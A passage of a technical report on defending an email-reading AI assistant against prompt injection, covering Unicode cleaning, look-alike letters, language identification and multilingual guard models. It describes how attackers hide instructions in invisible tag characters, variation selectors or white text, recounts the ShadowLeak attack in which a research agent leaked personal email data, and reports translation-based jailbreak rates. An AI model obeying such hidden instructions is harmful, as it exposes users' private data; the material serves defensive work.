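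NFKC can also change what a text means. It turns "10¼ hours" into "101⁄4 hours", because it replaces the fraction with separate digits and a slash. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text. Its FAQ recommends NFC for comparing equivalent strings and NFKC for loose matching. The pipeline can therefore give the model NFC text and run phrase searches on a temporary NFKC copy. Neither form removes zero-width characters or replaces a Cyrillic letter with the Latin letter it resembles.

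### Invisible characters and the languages that need them

A zero-width space between the syllables of "invoice" leaves the word looking normal but stops a search from finding it. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains that the character properly marks where a line can break in languages written without spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer. A cleaner should therefore keep it in Thai but can safely delete it between two Latin letters.

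Two other zero-width characters, the joiner and the non-joiner, control how neighbouring letters connect, so deleting them can change a word. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives a Persian example in which the same six letters mean "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without one. The Malayalam word for eyewitness is misspelt without its non-joiner. A filter that deletes every zero-width character would corrupt some Persian and Malayalam emails before the model reads them.

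The same standard describes where joiners and non-joiners belong. Roughly, a non-joiner may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, and either character may follow a virama, an Indic sign that suppresses a consonant's vowel, if the surrounding letters fit the pattern. The Unicode Consortium wrote these rules for identifiers such as user names, so a program that applies them to emails must add exceptions, such as one for emoji that contain joiners. The rules also allow some joiners that make no visible difference, including most of those in Tamil, which needs a joiner in only one case. Running the rules should take little time because these characters are rare.

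Direction controls tell software to lay out text from right to left or left to right, which matters when an Arabic sentence contains an English name. The right-to-left override reverses the text after it. If an invoice contains this control followed by the digits 321, the screen shows 123. The office manager and the model would then read different account numbers, and deleting the control would not reveal which one the sender intended, so the pipeline should flag the number for a person to check. Overrides and several other direction controls come in pairs, so a program that deletes one must also delete the other. The Unicode Consortium advises against allowing these paired controls in the display name of an email address because they could rearrange the text around the name.

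Tag characters correspond one to one with the ASCII letters, digits and punctuation marks. They have no visible form by themselves, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Representing Additional Types of Flags*. Unicode added them to label the language of a text, later abandoned that use, and now uses them in some flag emoji. An attacker can spell out an English sentence in them, and a model that receives the characters may be able to read it. A cleaner can keep tag characters that form a listed flag, such as the flag of Scotland, which consists of a black flag, tag characters for "gbsct" and a closing tag, and remove all others. Checking only for a black flag at the start is not enough, because an attacker could put one in front of a hidden sentence.

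Variation selectors, which choose between versions of a character, need a similar rule. There are 256 numbered selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so a row of them can store hidden data. A cleaner can delete any selector that isn't part of a valid combination listed by the Unicode Consortium, because it has no effect on the display.

The table shows what indiscriminate cleaning does to some harmless text.

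| Before | Operation | After |
|---|---|---|
| "résumé" with separate accents | NFC | "résumé" with single accented letters |
| "ﬁle" with f and i as one character | NFKC | "file" |
| "20 m²" | NFKC | "20 m2" |
| "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala | Delete joiners | A malformed first word |
| Emoji of a woman at a laptop | Delete joiners | A woman and a separate laptop |
| Flag of Scotland | Delete tag characters | A plain black flag |

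### Look-alike letters

The Cyrillic letter а looks like the Latin a but is a different character. If someone writes "paypal" with a Cyrillic а, a reader won't notice, but a search for "paypal" will miss it. No normalisation form helps, because Unicode treats the two letters as unrelated.

Software can find many such words by checking which scripts their letters belong to. It lists the scripts in which each character is used, and if no script is common to all the characters, the word mixes scripts, as "paypal" does when written with a Cyrillic а. Digits and most punctuation count as belonging to every script, and the method allows for Japanese, which ordinarily combines several. The test should apply to single words rather than whole emails, since a Russian email can name an American company in Latin letters. Hyphens should separate words, or the test would flag "USB-кабель", the ordinary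 Russian for "USB cable".

This test misses a word written entirely in look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "scope", which has a double made only of Cyrillic letters. Its comparison method handles both cases. It puts the characters in display order, decomposes them, removes the invisible ones, and replaces each remaining character with a standard representative of all those that look like it. After another decomposition, the result is the word's skeleton, and

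X and Y are confusable if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y).

The skeleton is only for comparison. The digit 1 and the lowercase letter l share a representative, so the skeleton of "111" is "lll", and replacing an invoice's text with its skeleton would corrupt the numbers. Skeletons can also differ between Unicode versions, so stored ones need recomputing after an update. The method is deliberately broad, and the Unicode Consortium warns that a search for any word with a look-alike in another script will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. A narrower rule would flag a word only if the surrounding text is in another script and the word's skeleton matches a term that matters to the company, such as a supplier's name. Comparing skeletons can also expose look-alike domain names.

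### Removing, replacing and flagging

The cleaner should remove material that has no legitimate use where it appears, such as a tag character outside a flag emoji. But removing material can join the text around it into a new phrase. If a filter searches for "account number" before the cleaner deletes a hidden element from the middle of "number", the filter misses the phrase and the model receives it intact. The filter should therefore run after the cleaner. The company should also keep the original file where the model can't read it, because an investigator may need the deleted text.

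Replacing content instead of just deleting it preserves its position. For example, a paragraph break in place of a hidden block keeps the sentences on either side from running together. A simple replacement is not enough for Unicode's three annotation characters, which separate a text from a note attached to it. If software deletes these characters but keeps the note, the note gets mixed into the text, and the Unicode Consortium warns that the result can be unreadable or even have the opposite meaning. A program that does not support annotations should remove the note as well.

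Flagging is best for ambiguous cases, such as an unusual joiner or a word in mixed scripts. The flag should go to ordinary software, which can stop the assistant from opening the email's links. Telling the model about the problem is much less reliable. In another test by Lan and colleagues, the software put tags around the page's text and told the model never to treat the text inside them as instructions. The attack still succeeded in all 30 runs. A general warning in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, lowered the success rate to 67%, and using both the warning and the tags lowered it to 57%. Larger models may follow such warnings more often, but a rule that blocks the links does not depend on the model.

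### ShadowLeak

*ShadowLeak*, from the security company Radware, describes a 2025 attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers material for reports and can search a user's Gmail account. The researchers sent an email whose HTML could hide instructions in tiny or white type. When the user asked for a report on the day's messages, the agent read the instructions, took personal details from another email and sent them to an outside server in a web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company could not have seen it on its own network.

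Direct instructions to send the data failed. The attack worked reliably only after the researchers rewrote the email several times to make the request look like an authorised office procedure. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that Radware notified OpenAI on 18 June, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August and marked the case as resolved on 3 September. Radware saw no sign that criminals had used the attack.

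The fix that became public restricted outgoing requests and did not clean emails. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding data to the URLs it opens, and the same researcher later found a way around this restriction.

Cleaning the email would have removed any invisible instructions, but the same instructions in visible text might have worked just as well, because Deep Research could read the message before the user had opened it. Radware calls cleaning valuable but far less effective against this kind of manipulation, and recommends monitoring whether an agent's actions match the user's request. Radware has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a product for protecting agents, but the attack supports its claim about cleaning.

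### How far cleaning reduces attacks

Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed on public web pages were in parts that browsers never display, so a cleaner that kept only displayed text would have kept them from reaching a model. An assistant that already converts pages to plain text would gain less from such a cleaner, because the conversion discards most of these parts.

The people who wrote those injections had no reason to expect a cleaner, and counting the injections does not show whether cleaning reduces successful attacks. To measure that, a tester would have to run the same attacks on the same assistant with and without cleaning, then let the attackers rewrite the ones that failed. Lan and colleagues tested eight defensive set-ups, none of which cleaned the page. In their tests, an instruction in the page body succeeded in every run. Since an attacker can make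 body text visible, this suggests that a rewritten attack might also succeed.

No cleaning step can remove an instruction written in plain view without judging what it means. "Please send last month's statement to our new auditor" could be a genuine request from the supplier or the start of a theft, and the text would be the same either way. Cleaning does force the attacker to write where a person could notice, but this helps only if someone reads the email before the assistant acts on it.

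## How language identification works and how accurate it is

Language identification assigns a language label, with a score, to a piece of text. A pipeline runs it on the cleaned text because some later filters work well in only a few languages. The software, called a language identifier, relies mostly on how often short sequences of letters occur. It is almost always right about long, well-edited text in a major language, but makes more mistakes on invoices, email footers and web menus, and on languages with little training text.

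### Character n-grams

A character n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive characters, so a trigram has three. With an underscore for the space, the phrase "we paid" contains the trigrams `we_`, `e_p`, `_pa`, `pai` and `aid`. Languages differ in how often they use each sequence. For example, `the` and `ing` are common in English text, while `een` and `ijk` are common in Dutch. Developers estimate these frequencies from texts in known languages. The method works on new words, because they usually contain familiar sequences, and on Thai and Chinese, which do not put spaces between words.

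Sometimes the script is enough to identify the language. For example, text in Greek letters is nearly always Greek. But hundreds of languages use Latin letters, and the identifier has to tell them apart by their n-grams.

### A worked example with naive Bayes

Naive Bayes is the simplest common method. For each language, it multiplies the probabilities of all the n-grams in the text, then compares the results:

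P(language | text) = P(language) × P(text | language) / (the sum of the same product over all languages)

The method is called "naive" because it treats each n-gram as independent of the others. The table shows the scores for "we paid" as English and as Dutch, using invented frequencies per 10,000 trigrams.

| Trigram | English | Dutch | English ÷ Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `we_` | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| `e_p` | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
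| `_pa` | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| `pai` | 2 | 0.25 | 8 |
| `aid` | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |

Multiplying the last column gives 300, so the phrase is 300 times as probable in English as in Dutch. If the two languages were equally likely at the start, the probability of English is 300/301, or 99.7%. If the text stops after "we pa", only the first three trigrams remain, so the ratio falls to 3.75 and the probability to 79%. With just "we" and a space, the probability is 67%, and no method could be certain because "we" is a word in both languages.

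The starting probabilities matter most for short text. If 95% of an office's mail is English and the rest Dutch, an identifier that starts from these proportions would give English a probability of 97% after reading "we" and a space. Using those proportions makes the identifier right more often overall, but also more likely to miss the rare Dutch email.

The 99.7% is too high because the trigrams are not independent. `pai` and `aid` share two letters, so the second adds less evidence than the calculation assumes. Repeating "we paid" in the email would raise the ratio to about 90,000, although the repetition adds no new evidence about the language. Naive Bayes therefore often gives long texts a score close to 100% even when the label is wrong.

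A sequence that never occurred in a language's training text would have a probability of zero and rule the language out. Developers therefore give unseen sequences a small probability, but the size of that probability can cause errors. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes UniLID, a form of naive Bayes that uses subword tokens, or pieces of words, and splits the text into the most probable pieces for each language. Its basic version gave each unseen token nearly eight times the probability in a language with a tenth as much training text, so it could mislabel unfamiliar text as a rare language. Two groups of languages, most of them with little training text, made up 3.8% of the test lines, but about a third of all wrong labels named one of these languages. Two corrections reduced the problem, one of which capped the probability of unseen tokens.

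### fastText and the common identifiers

fastText, a text classifier from 2017, is the basis of several widely used identifiers. It stores a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each word and character n-gram. To label a text, it averages the vectors of all the words and n-grams in it and passes the result to a linear classifier, which has a list of weights for each language:

h = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

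score(language) = w(language) · h

P(language | text) = exp(score(language)) / (the sum of exp(score) over all languages)

The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. During training, the software adjusts the vectors and weights until the correct labels receive high probabilities. Like naive Bayes with trigrams, fastText largely ignores the order of the n-grams.

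The last step makes the probabilities of the identifier's supported languages add up to 100%, so a text in any other language still receives one of the supported labels, sometimes with a high probability.

| Identifier | Method | Languages | Neural network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | Naive Bayes | 97 | No |
| CLD2 (Google) | Naive Bayes | 158 | No |
| CLD3 (Google) | Small network that reads n-gram frequencies | About 100 | Yes |
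| lid.176 | fastText | 176 | Borderline |
| OpenLID-v3 | fastText | 194, plus "not a language" | Borderline |
| GlotLID | fastText | About 1,900 | Borderline |
| UniLID | Naive Bayes on subword tokens | 1,940 labels | No |
| AfroLID | Transformer, the design behind most language models | 517 | Yes |

The fastText identifiers are borderline neural networks because they train their vectors as a neural network does but lack the nonlinear layers that let a network combine features in complex ways. OpenLID and GlotLID differ mainly in their training data. OpenLID uses only openly licensed text, while GlotLID includes text under more restrictive licences to cover more languages.

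A company that needs to identify an unusual language may have only a few examples of it. When Meister and colleagues trained UniLID and fastText on five texts per language, UniLID labelled 69% of the test texts correctly and fastText 10.5%. With a full training set, the basic version of UniLID did slightly worse than fastText on the largest test. UniLID can add or drop a language without retraining the others.

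Language identification is usually fast enough to run on a whole mailbox. On a desktop-class Apple chip, CLD2 labelled about 43,700 sentences a second, GlotLID 3,100 and AfroLID 66. GlotLID would need about 11 minutes to label 100,000 emails of 20 segments each.

### Accuracy on real web text

Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) report these speeds in *CommonLID*, where they also test eight identifiers on web text that people had labelled by hand. They collected documents from two web archives, using existing identifiers to find candidates in each language. More than eighty annotators then highlighted the lines written in languages they knew. The finished set has 373,230 lines in 109 languages.

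The labels seem fairly reliable. Before the final clean-up, 13% of the lines had labels from more than one person, and those labels differed on only 3.2% of these lines. More than half of the disagreements were between kinds of Arabic. But the selection of lines probably makes the test too easy. The researchers removed lines of fewer than ten characters, and they used existing identifiers to choose candidate lines, so the test contains little text that all of those identifiers miss.

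The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives each identifier's average over the languages it supports, with every language counting equally. For comparison, it includes results on FLORES+, a set of professionally translated, relatively formal sentences. The fastText model here comes from the translation project No Language Left Behind and is not lid.176.

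| Identifier | CommonLID F1 (languages) | FLORES+ F1 (languages) |
|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 79.3 (68) | 87.8 (105) |
| fastText | 72.6 (74) | 92.2 (182) |
| GlotLID | 68.6 (96) | 96.5 (204) |
| OpenLID-v2 | 68.0 (76) | 90.4 (193) |
| CLD3 | 66.2 (55) | 71.5 (78) |
| pyFranc | 61.3 (70) | 80.4 (160) |
| FUN-LangID | 57.8 (86) | 86.2 (165) |
| AfroLID | 43.5 (23) | 67.9 (49) |

Every identifier scored lower on web text, and GlotLID lost 28 points. The ranking is less informative, because CLD2's average excludes many difficult languages that GlotLID supports. If unsupported languages count as zero, GlotLID leads on CommonLID with 60.4, against 49.5 for CLD2. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues combine all their test sets, GlotLID also leads on the 76 languages that every identifier except AfroLID supports, with 91.6 against 84.7 for CLD2.

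Some of the CommonLID errors may come from overlapping labels more than from confusion between languages, since the set has separate labels for Arabic and Modern Standard Arabic, and for Chinese and Mandarin. Meister and colleagues found that the corrected version of UniLID reached 86% accuracy on CommonLID using a measure that allows for such overlaps. That figure gives more weight to languages with many lines, so it is not directly comparable with the averages in the table.

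Large language models did no better in the same study. On a smaller sample covering the 76 shared languages, GPT-5 scored 91.8 and GlotLID 93.5. Across 1,351 languages the gap widened, with GPT-5 at 70.3 and GlotLID at 90.0. These results don't cover GPT-5's successors, but a small identifier also needs far less compute.

Identifiers also make mistakes on major languages when the writing is informal. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight identifiers on formal translations, children's stories, sentences written for reading aloud, tweets and a mixed collection. For the languages with the most training data, GlotLID scored 99.7 on the formal translations and 75.4 on tweets. The best overall score on tweets, 77.4, came from langid.py, an older identifier with only 97 labels. The tweets cover few languages, and an identifier with fewer labels has fewer chances to choose an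 obscure one.

Restricting the labels to languages the office expects can therefore help. But text in any other language will then get one of those labels, so the identifier also needs a way to reject doubtful results.

A language identifier can score very well on test data and still be unreliable for a rare language. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier identifier that had a median F1 of 98% on test data, but a median precision of only 5% when its developers used it to collect web text by language. The cause is the low base rate, as with rare attacks. When nearly all pages are in other languages, mislabeling even a tiny share of them can produce more wrong labels than right ones.

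### Closely related languages and missing labels

When a language identifier has no label for a language, it often labels text in that language as a related one. OpenLID-v2 had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic letters but not in Latin letters, although Serbian is commonly written in both. In a large web collection that used OpenLID-v2, half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian in Latin letters. OpenLID-v2 also labelled Francoprovençal, which it did not support, as Ligurian. Fedorova and colleagues use the term "trash bin" for a language like Ligurian whose label is given to text in other languages.

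OpenLID-v3 added the missing Serbian label, but Serbian, Bosnian and Croatian remained hard to separate. On text from Twitter users, it found only 31% of the Serbian in Latin letters, although everything it labeled Serbian was Serbian. Only 37% of what it labeled Bosnian was Bosnian. A person can often tell Serbian from Croatian by the spelling of one word, such as "mleko" (Serbian) or "mlijeko" (Croatian) for milk, but shared words seem to outweigh this clue in the identifier's calculation. Some sentences contain no distinguishing feature, so even a native speaker could not label them.

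Such problems don't show up on general benchmarks. OpenLID-v3's precision for Danish was 99% on FLORES+, a general benchmark, but 82% on a set built to test the Scandinavian languages. A Norwegian speaker rechecked another set and found that 40% of its samples in Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, were also valid in Bokmål, the other standard.

These confusions often do not matter to a filter. If the next step would treat Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian alike, the software can add up their scores and return one label for the group. A sentence that scores 0.35, 0.33 and 0.27 for the three languages is hard to assign to any one of them, but the group's score is 0.95. Fedorova and colleagues similarly merged eight kinds of Arabic into one label.

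Official support for a language doesn't guarantee useful accuracy. In *SomaliWeb v1*, Dahir (2026) tested three identifiers on 200 texts, 40 each in Somali, English, Arabic, French and Swahili. lid.176 identified only 3 of the 40 Somali texts. GlotLID missed 11 of the 40, labelling them as other African languages written in Latin letters, such as Oromo and Wolof. langdetect, an older statistical program, had the highest F1 for Somali at 0.88, against 0.83 for GlotLID, but their uncertainty ranges overlap.

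The test was small and had a single annotator. Overall accuracy was between 60% and 79.5%, which is low for a set that includes English and French, so the texts may have been unusually hard or some labels may not have matched. Even so, the result of 3 out of 40 is reason enough for a company that expects Somali mail to run its own test before using lid.176. langdetect uses random sampling, so its results are repeatable only if the developer fixes the random seed, as Dahir did.

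### Short text, boilerplate and romanised text

An identifier trained on encyclopedia articles may do badly on short messages. Meister and colleagues trained fastText and UniLID on Wikipedia text and tested them on short sentences from volunteers in 201 languages. fastText scored an F1 of 0.16 and UniLID 0.42, but both scored about 0.85 on formal legal text in 142 languages. Typing errors do less damage in longer text. fastText still labelled 89% of Wikipedia paragraphs correctly after a quarter of their characters were replaced at random.

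Boilerplate, such as menus, footers and lists of names, contains few ordinary words. GlotLID labelled the line "Tags: Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F." as Banjar, a language of Indonesia. It also labelled an English reference to boxing records as Scots and a French line about Calvin Klein as Northern Sotho. People struggle with such text too. Annotators for CommonLID gave "Post a Comment" five different language labels, presumably because it appeared on pages in other languages. The supplier's invoice is mostly similar material, including company names, addresses, dates and product codes.

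Ortiz Suarez and colleagues converted the text to lower case and removed digits, punctuation and extra spaces before running the identifiers, and found that this made the results more robust. A pipeline can clean a temporary copy in the same way, also removing web and email addresses, and still give the model the original text.

Romanised text is text in Latin letters from a language that normally uses another script. For example, someone with an English keyboard might write "kal bill bhej dena", Hindi for "send the bill tomorrow". If an identifier's Hindi training data was all in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, none of the n-grams it learned for Hindi match, and it has to choose among the languages it was trained on in Latin letters. GlotLID has separate labels for different scripts of the same language, but this helps only where its training data included romanised text. None of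 the tests above gives a separate score for romanised text, so a company that receives a lot of it has to measure the accuracy itself.

Evaluators can also misidentify a language. One line in CommonLID is in Uyghur but written in Latin letters instead of the usual Arabic script. Its reference label is Uzbek, so GlotLID's answer of Uyghur counts as an error even though it appears to be correct.

### Setting a threshold and allowing "undetermined"

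An identifier's score is usually not the probability that its label is correct, although it looks like one. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. The corrected version of UniLID is called "calibrated", but Meister and colleagues explain that they did not measure calibration in this sense.

The same score can also mean different things in different languages. Builders of web collections have used fixed cut-offs of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.7. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, instead trained small language models on the text that remained at various cut-offs and compared their performance. For Arabic and Russian, cut-offs above 0.8 worked best. For Swahili, the best was about 0.3, which already removed almost 65% of the text. They settled on a formula based on the scores of all the text that received a given label:

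threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

If a language's scores have a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold is 0.85. With a median of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.30, the formula gives 0.20, so the threshold is the lower limit, 0.30.

The formula suits people who collect training data, since they can discard doubtful pages. But a mail pipeline still has to handle doubtful emails, so its identifier should be able to return "undetermined". To choose a threshold, the company can label a sample of its mail by hand and count the errors at several values. The table shows invented results for 1,000 segments that an identifier labelled as German.

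| Threshold | Labels accepted | Undetermined | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 80 (8.0%) |
| 0.5 | 930 | 70 | 40 (4.3%) |
| 0.7 | 860 | 140 | 17 (2.0%) |
| 0.9 | 700 | 300 | 7 (1.0%) |

If the company can tolerate 2% wrong labels, it would choose a threshold of 0.7. Because the sample is limited, the true error rate at that threshold could be from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The uncertainty is much greater for rare languages. Even if all 40 labels in a sample were right, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%. The sample should include short messages, invoices and languages that the identifier doesn't support, since a threshold chosen on clean paragraphs would be too low for them.

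The score is only one reason to withhold a label. A program could return "undetermined" if any of these conditions holds:

- The text has too few letters left after the removal of digits, names and addresses.
- The highest score is below the threshold for that language or group.
- The highest score is only slightly above the second highest.
- Two identifiers disagree.

Requiring OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID to agree on a label raises precision but leaves more text unlabeled. On the Scandinavian test set, it raised precision for Danish from 82% with OpenLID-v3 alone to 89%, while recall fell from 84% to 81%. On the Twitter text in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, the two never agreed, so every text would have been undetermined.

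The program should store the reason with the result, because a two-word reply and a long letter in an unsupported language need different handling. It should also keep "undetermined" separate from "not a language", OpenLID-v3's label for code, damaged text and similar material. OpenLID-v3 sometimes gives that label to ordinary but ungrammatical writing, such as long run-on sentences in Croatian, so a passage with the label may still contain instructions.

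### Labelling segments as well as the whole document

A single label for the whole email gives its main language and can miss a passage in another language. If an attacker adds a 120-character German sentence to an 1,800-character English invoice, the sentence makes up about 6% of the text, and its n-grams contribute roughly that share of fastText's average. In naive Bayes, the evidence from the English text outweighs the evidence from the German sentence. Both methods would return "English" with a high score, and any filter chosen using that label would process the German sentence as English.

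An identifier's second-highest-scoring label is a poor guide to a second language in a text. Ojo and colleagues tested identifiers on sentences that mix two languages, covering ten language pairs, and took the two highest-scoring labels as each identifier's answer. Most identifiers almost never got both languages right, and they usually found only one. The best result was OpenLID's 16% on Basque and Spanish, and no identifier exceeded 6.3% on English and German.

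Dividing the text and labelling each segment separately works better. Line breaks and HTML paragraphs are convenient places to cut. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also used line breaks, because it is difficult to split text into sentences reliably in many languages. The program can join very short segments to their neighbours, as long as they come from the same field and the same author.

An attacker can put the German sentence in the middle of a long English paragraph. The program can handle this by checking overlapping windows, for instance 200-character windows that start every 100 characters. A 120-character sentence then always fills more than half of at least one window. Shorter windows would contain less of the surrounding English but also give the identifier less evidence.

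More labels also mean more errors. If an email has 40 segments, each with an independent 1% chance of a wrong label, about a third of such emails will have at least one wrong label. The program should therefore accept a segment label that differs from the whole document's only if the segment meets a minimum length and the label has a higher score than is normally required. Otherwise, labeling the segment "undetermined" is safer than copying the document's label, which would hide the German sentence again.

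When languages alternate within a sentence, as in "please kal tak bill bhej dena" (English and Hindi), splitting the text into segments does not solve the problem because every segment contains both languages. A second identifier may give a different answer from the first, in which case the program would return "undetermined", but both may also return the same dominant language and miss the other.

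## Deciding what to do with a text once its language is known

A pipeline needs a language label mainly because its guard model returns a verdict on any text, even in a language its developers never tested. If the supplier's invoice arrives in Amharic and the guard's training data contained almost no Amharic, a verdict of "safe" is weak evidence. With the label, ordinary software can detect this case and handle the email differently, for example by using another guard or preventing the assistant from opening links.

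### How well models and guards work in other languages

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on, and sent them to GPT-4. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that the share that got past the model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Languages with more training text had much lower rates. GPT-4 has since had several generations of successors, so the 79% is now mostly of historical interest.

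The best current models handle risk in African languages far better than small models do. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages and in English, with a language model scoring how well they handled risk. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, while the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. Weak models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answer was garbled, so a test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal will overstate their safety.

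Specialised guards did worse than general models at separating safe requests from unsafe ones. In the African languages, nearly half of the specialised guards had an F1 score of 53.1% or less. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while other guards mostly flagged harmless ones. Users will soon tell a company about false alarms, but it may never learn of a missed attack.

*SEALGuard* (Shan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar drops in Southeast Asian languages. Llama Guard's success rate against unsafe prompts was 59% in English, 50% in the multilingual test and 41% for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. The corresponding rates for OpenAI's moderation service were 60%, 29% and 22%.

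English is sometimes less safe than other languages. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), WildGuard caught 90.9% of harmful prompts in English and 73.6% in Russian, but Llama Guard 3 caught 62.3% in English and 69.6% in Russian. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) identifies 22 model configurations for which English was the least safe language. Developers can't predict how well a guard will work in a language from the amount of training text alone, so they have to test each guard in each language.

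Most of these tests use openly harmful requests, such as asking for bomb-making instructions. An injection may be a polite sentence about forwarding a bank statement, which a guard trained on such requests could easily miss. *MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) tested injections directly, inserting hostile instructions into emails, tables, code and other material in English and Bangla. It added a security notice to the prompt whenever its detector flagged the text. Across seven models, the average attack success rate fell from 31% to 21% in English and from 26% to 20% in Bangla. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell by 30 percentage points in English but only 12 in Bangla. The attacks came from templates and were machine-translated into Bangla, so attacks written by Bangla speakers could give different results.

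### When only the user's request changes language

A guard that checks an agent's actions usually reads the user's request, a log of what the agent has done so far, and the tool call it must judge. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, tests whether changing only the request's language changes the verdict. Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, contains 1,220 tool calls from 58 user requests. They translated the requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the logs, tool calls and correct labels unchanged.

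Guards can also change their verdicts at random, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured how often this happened when they altered only the spacing in a request. To separate the effect of language from that of wording, they reworded each request six ways in English.

The table shows results for six of the 19 guards. The last two columns give the largest change in any language, in percentage points.

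| Guard | Recall in English | False-positive rate in English | Largest loss of recall | Largest rise in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 1.2% | None | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (not tested in Swahili or Amharic) | 98.8% | 7.2% | 0.4 (Turkish) | 0.5 (Turkish) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 30.3% | None | 2.8 (Amharic) |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | 33.8% | 0.6 (French) | 5.0 (Amharic) |
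| TS-Guard 7.6B | 89.2% | 7.1% | 3.1 (Turkish) | 3.6 (German) |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | 17.2% | 7.4 (Amharic) | None |

The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Every statistically significant loss of recall was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B lost the most recall and caught fewer than half of the unsafe calls when the request was in Amharic. Several guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters blocked more harmless steps instead. The error rates of the frontier guards, which are the largest commercial models, changed by about one point at most.

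Guards built to check agents changed their verdicts most often. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% when only the spacing changed. These changes were not always harmful. ShieldAgent blocked fewer harmless steps in every other language than it did in English, and its recall did not fall. Rewording requests in English had less effect than translating them on every guard whose verdicts changed noticeably.

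Some individual changes are much larger than the averages. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps that followed an English request for a hotel in Paris, and 92% when the same request was in Turkish. Long requests that list several tasks caused trouble for several guards, so a test with only short requests would miss much of the problem.

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request altogether, so its stability does not show that it understands Amharic requests well. The log apparently contained everything it needed. In an office, whether an action is legitimate can depend on the request. Forwarding ten messages, for example, is fine if the office manager asked for it. A benchmark whose logs make the request unnecessary can't test such cases.

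LinguaGuardBench translates the trusted request but not the hostile content. Its results apply to an office manager who writes to her assistant in Turkish, but they don't show how a guard would handle a Turkish injection in an email to someone who writes in English. With only 58 requests, the published ranges probably also understate the uncertainty, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge.

### Five ways to handle an untested language

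The simplest policy is to reject any email in a language that the guard's developers have not tested. This takes almost no computing power, but the company loses legitimate mail, and an attacker can get around the rule by writing in English. The policy also makes little sense if the guard works as well in the rejected language as in the tested ones.

A second guard, tested in that language, keeps the email available. Shan and colleagues built SEALGuard by adapting a multilingual model to ten languages. It had a 97% success rate against unsafe and jailbreak prompts on their own benchmark, so a company should expect less on its own mail. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a small guard on 13 languages to cover 100. The larger version of this guard had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in eleven low-resource languages absent from its training data. Most of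 the non-English test data was machine-translated, and the guard's F1 was only 56.8 on a set of naturally collected, culturally specific texts. Azime and colleagues trained a guard with 270 million parameters that performed competitively in African languages with one about 30 times as large.

These guards are cheap enough to run on every email, but all three teams tested them on harmful content, not on hidden instructions to an assistant. A company that wants to use one against injections has to test it on injections it collects or writes in the relevant language. A large general model is an alternative, but it costs more per email and also raises false alarms. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to detect injections in web pages, and it flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean ones.

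Translating the email into English lets the company keep its existing guard. Bansal and Mishra's results give this approach some support. On a set of texts in Indian languages, the larger CREST model had an F1 of 81.8 on the originals and 84.9 on English translations. A stronger guard that did not support most of the original languages reached 91.4 on the translations. Most models in AFRIGUARD also did better in English, but there the English text was the original, so it contained no translation errors.

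*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes several such errors that its developers found while translating training data for a guard. One model refused to translate a harmful text and wrote the refusal in Swahili, so a filter for English refusals missed it. Another produced repetitive loops in over 27% of its Yoruba output. Models also tended to turn slang and abrupt messages into polished prose, which could remove signs that a guard relies on. Checking the translations automatically was also hard. In a test on Amharic, a model meant to verify them rejected 29 of 30 accurate translations.

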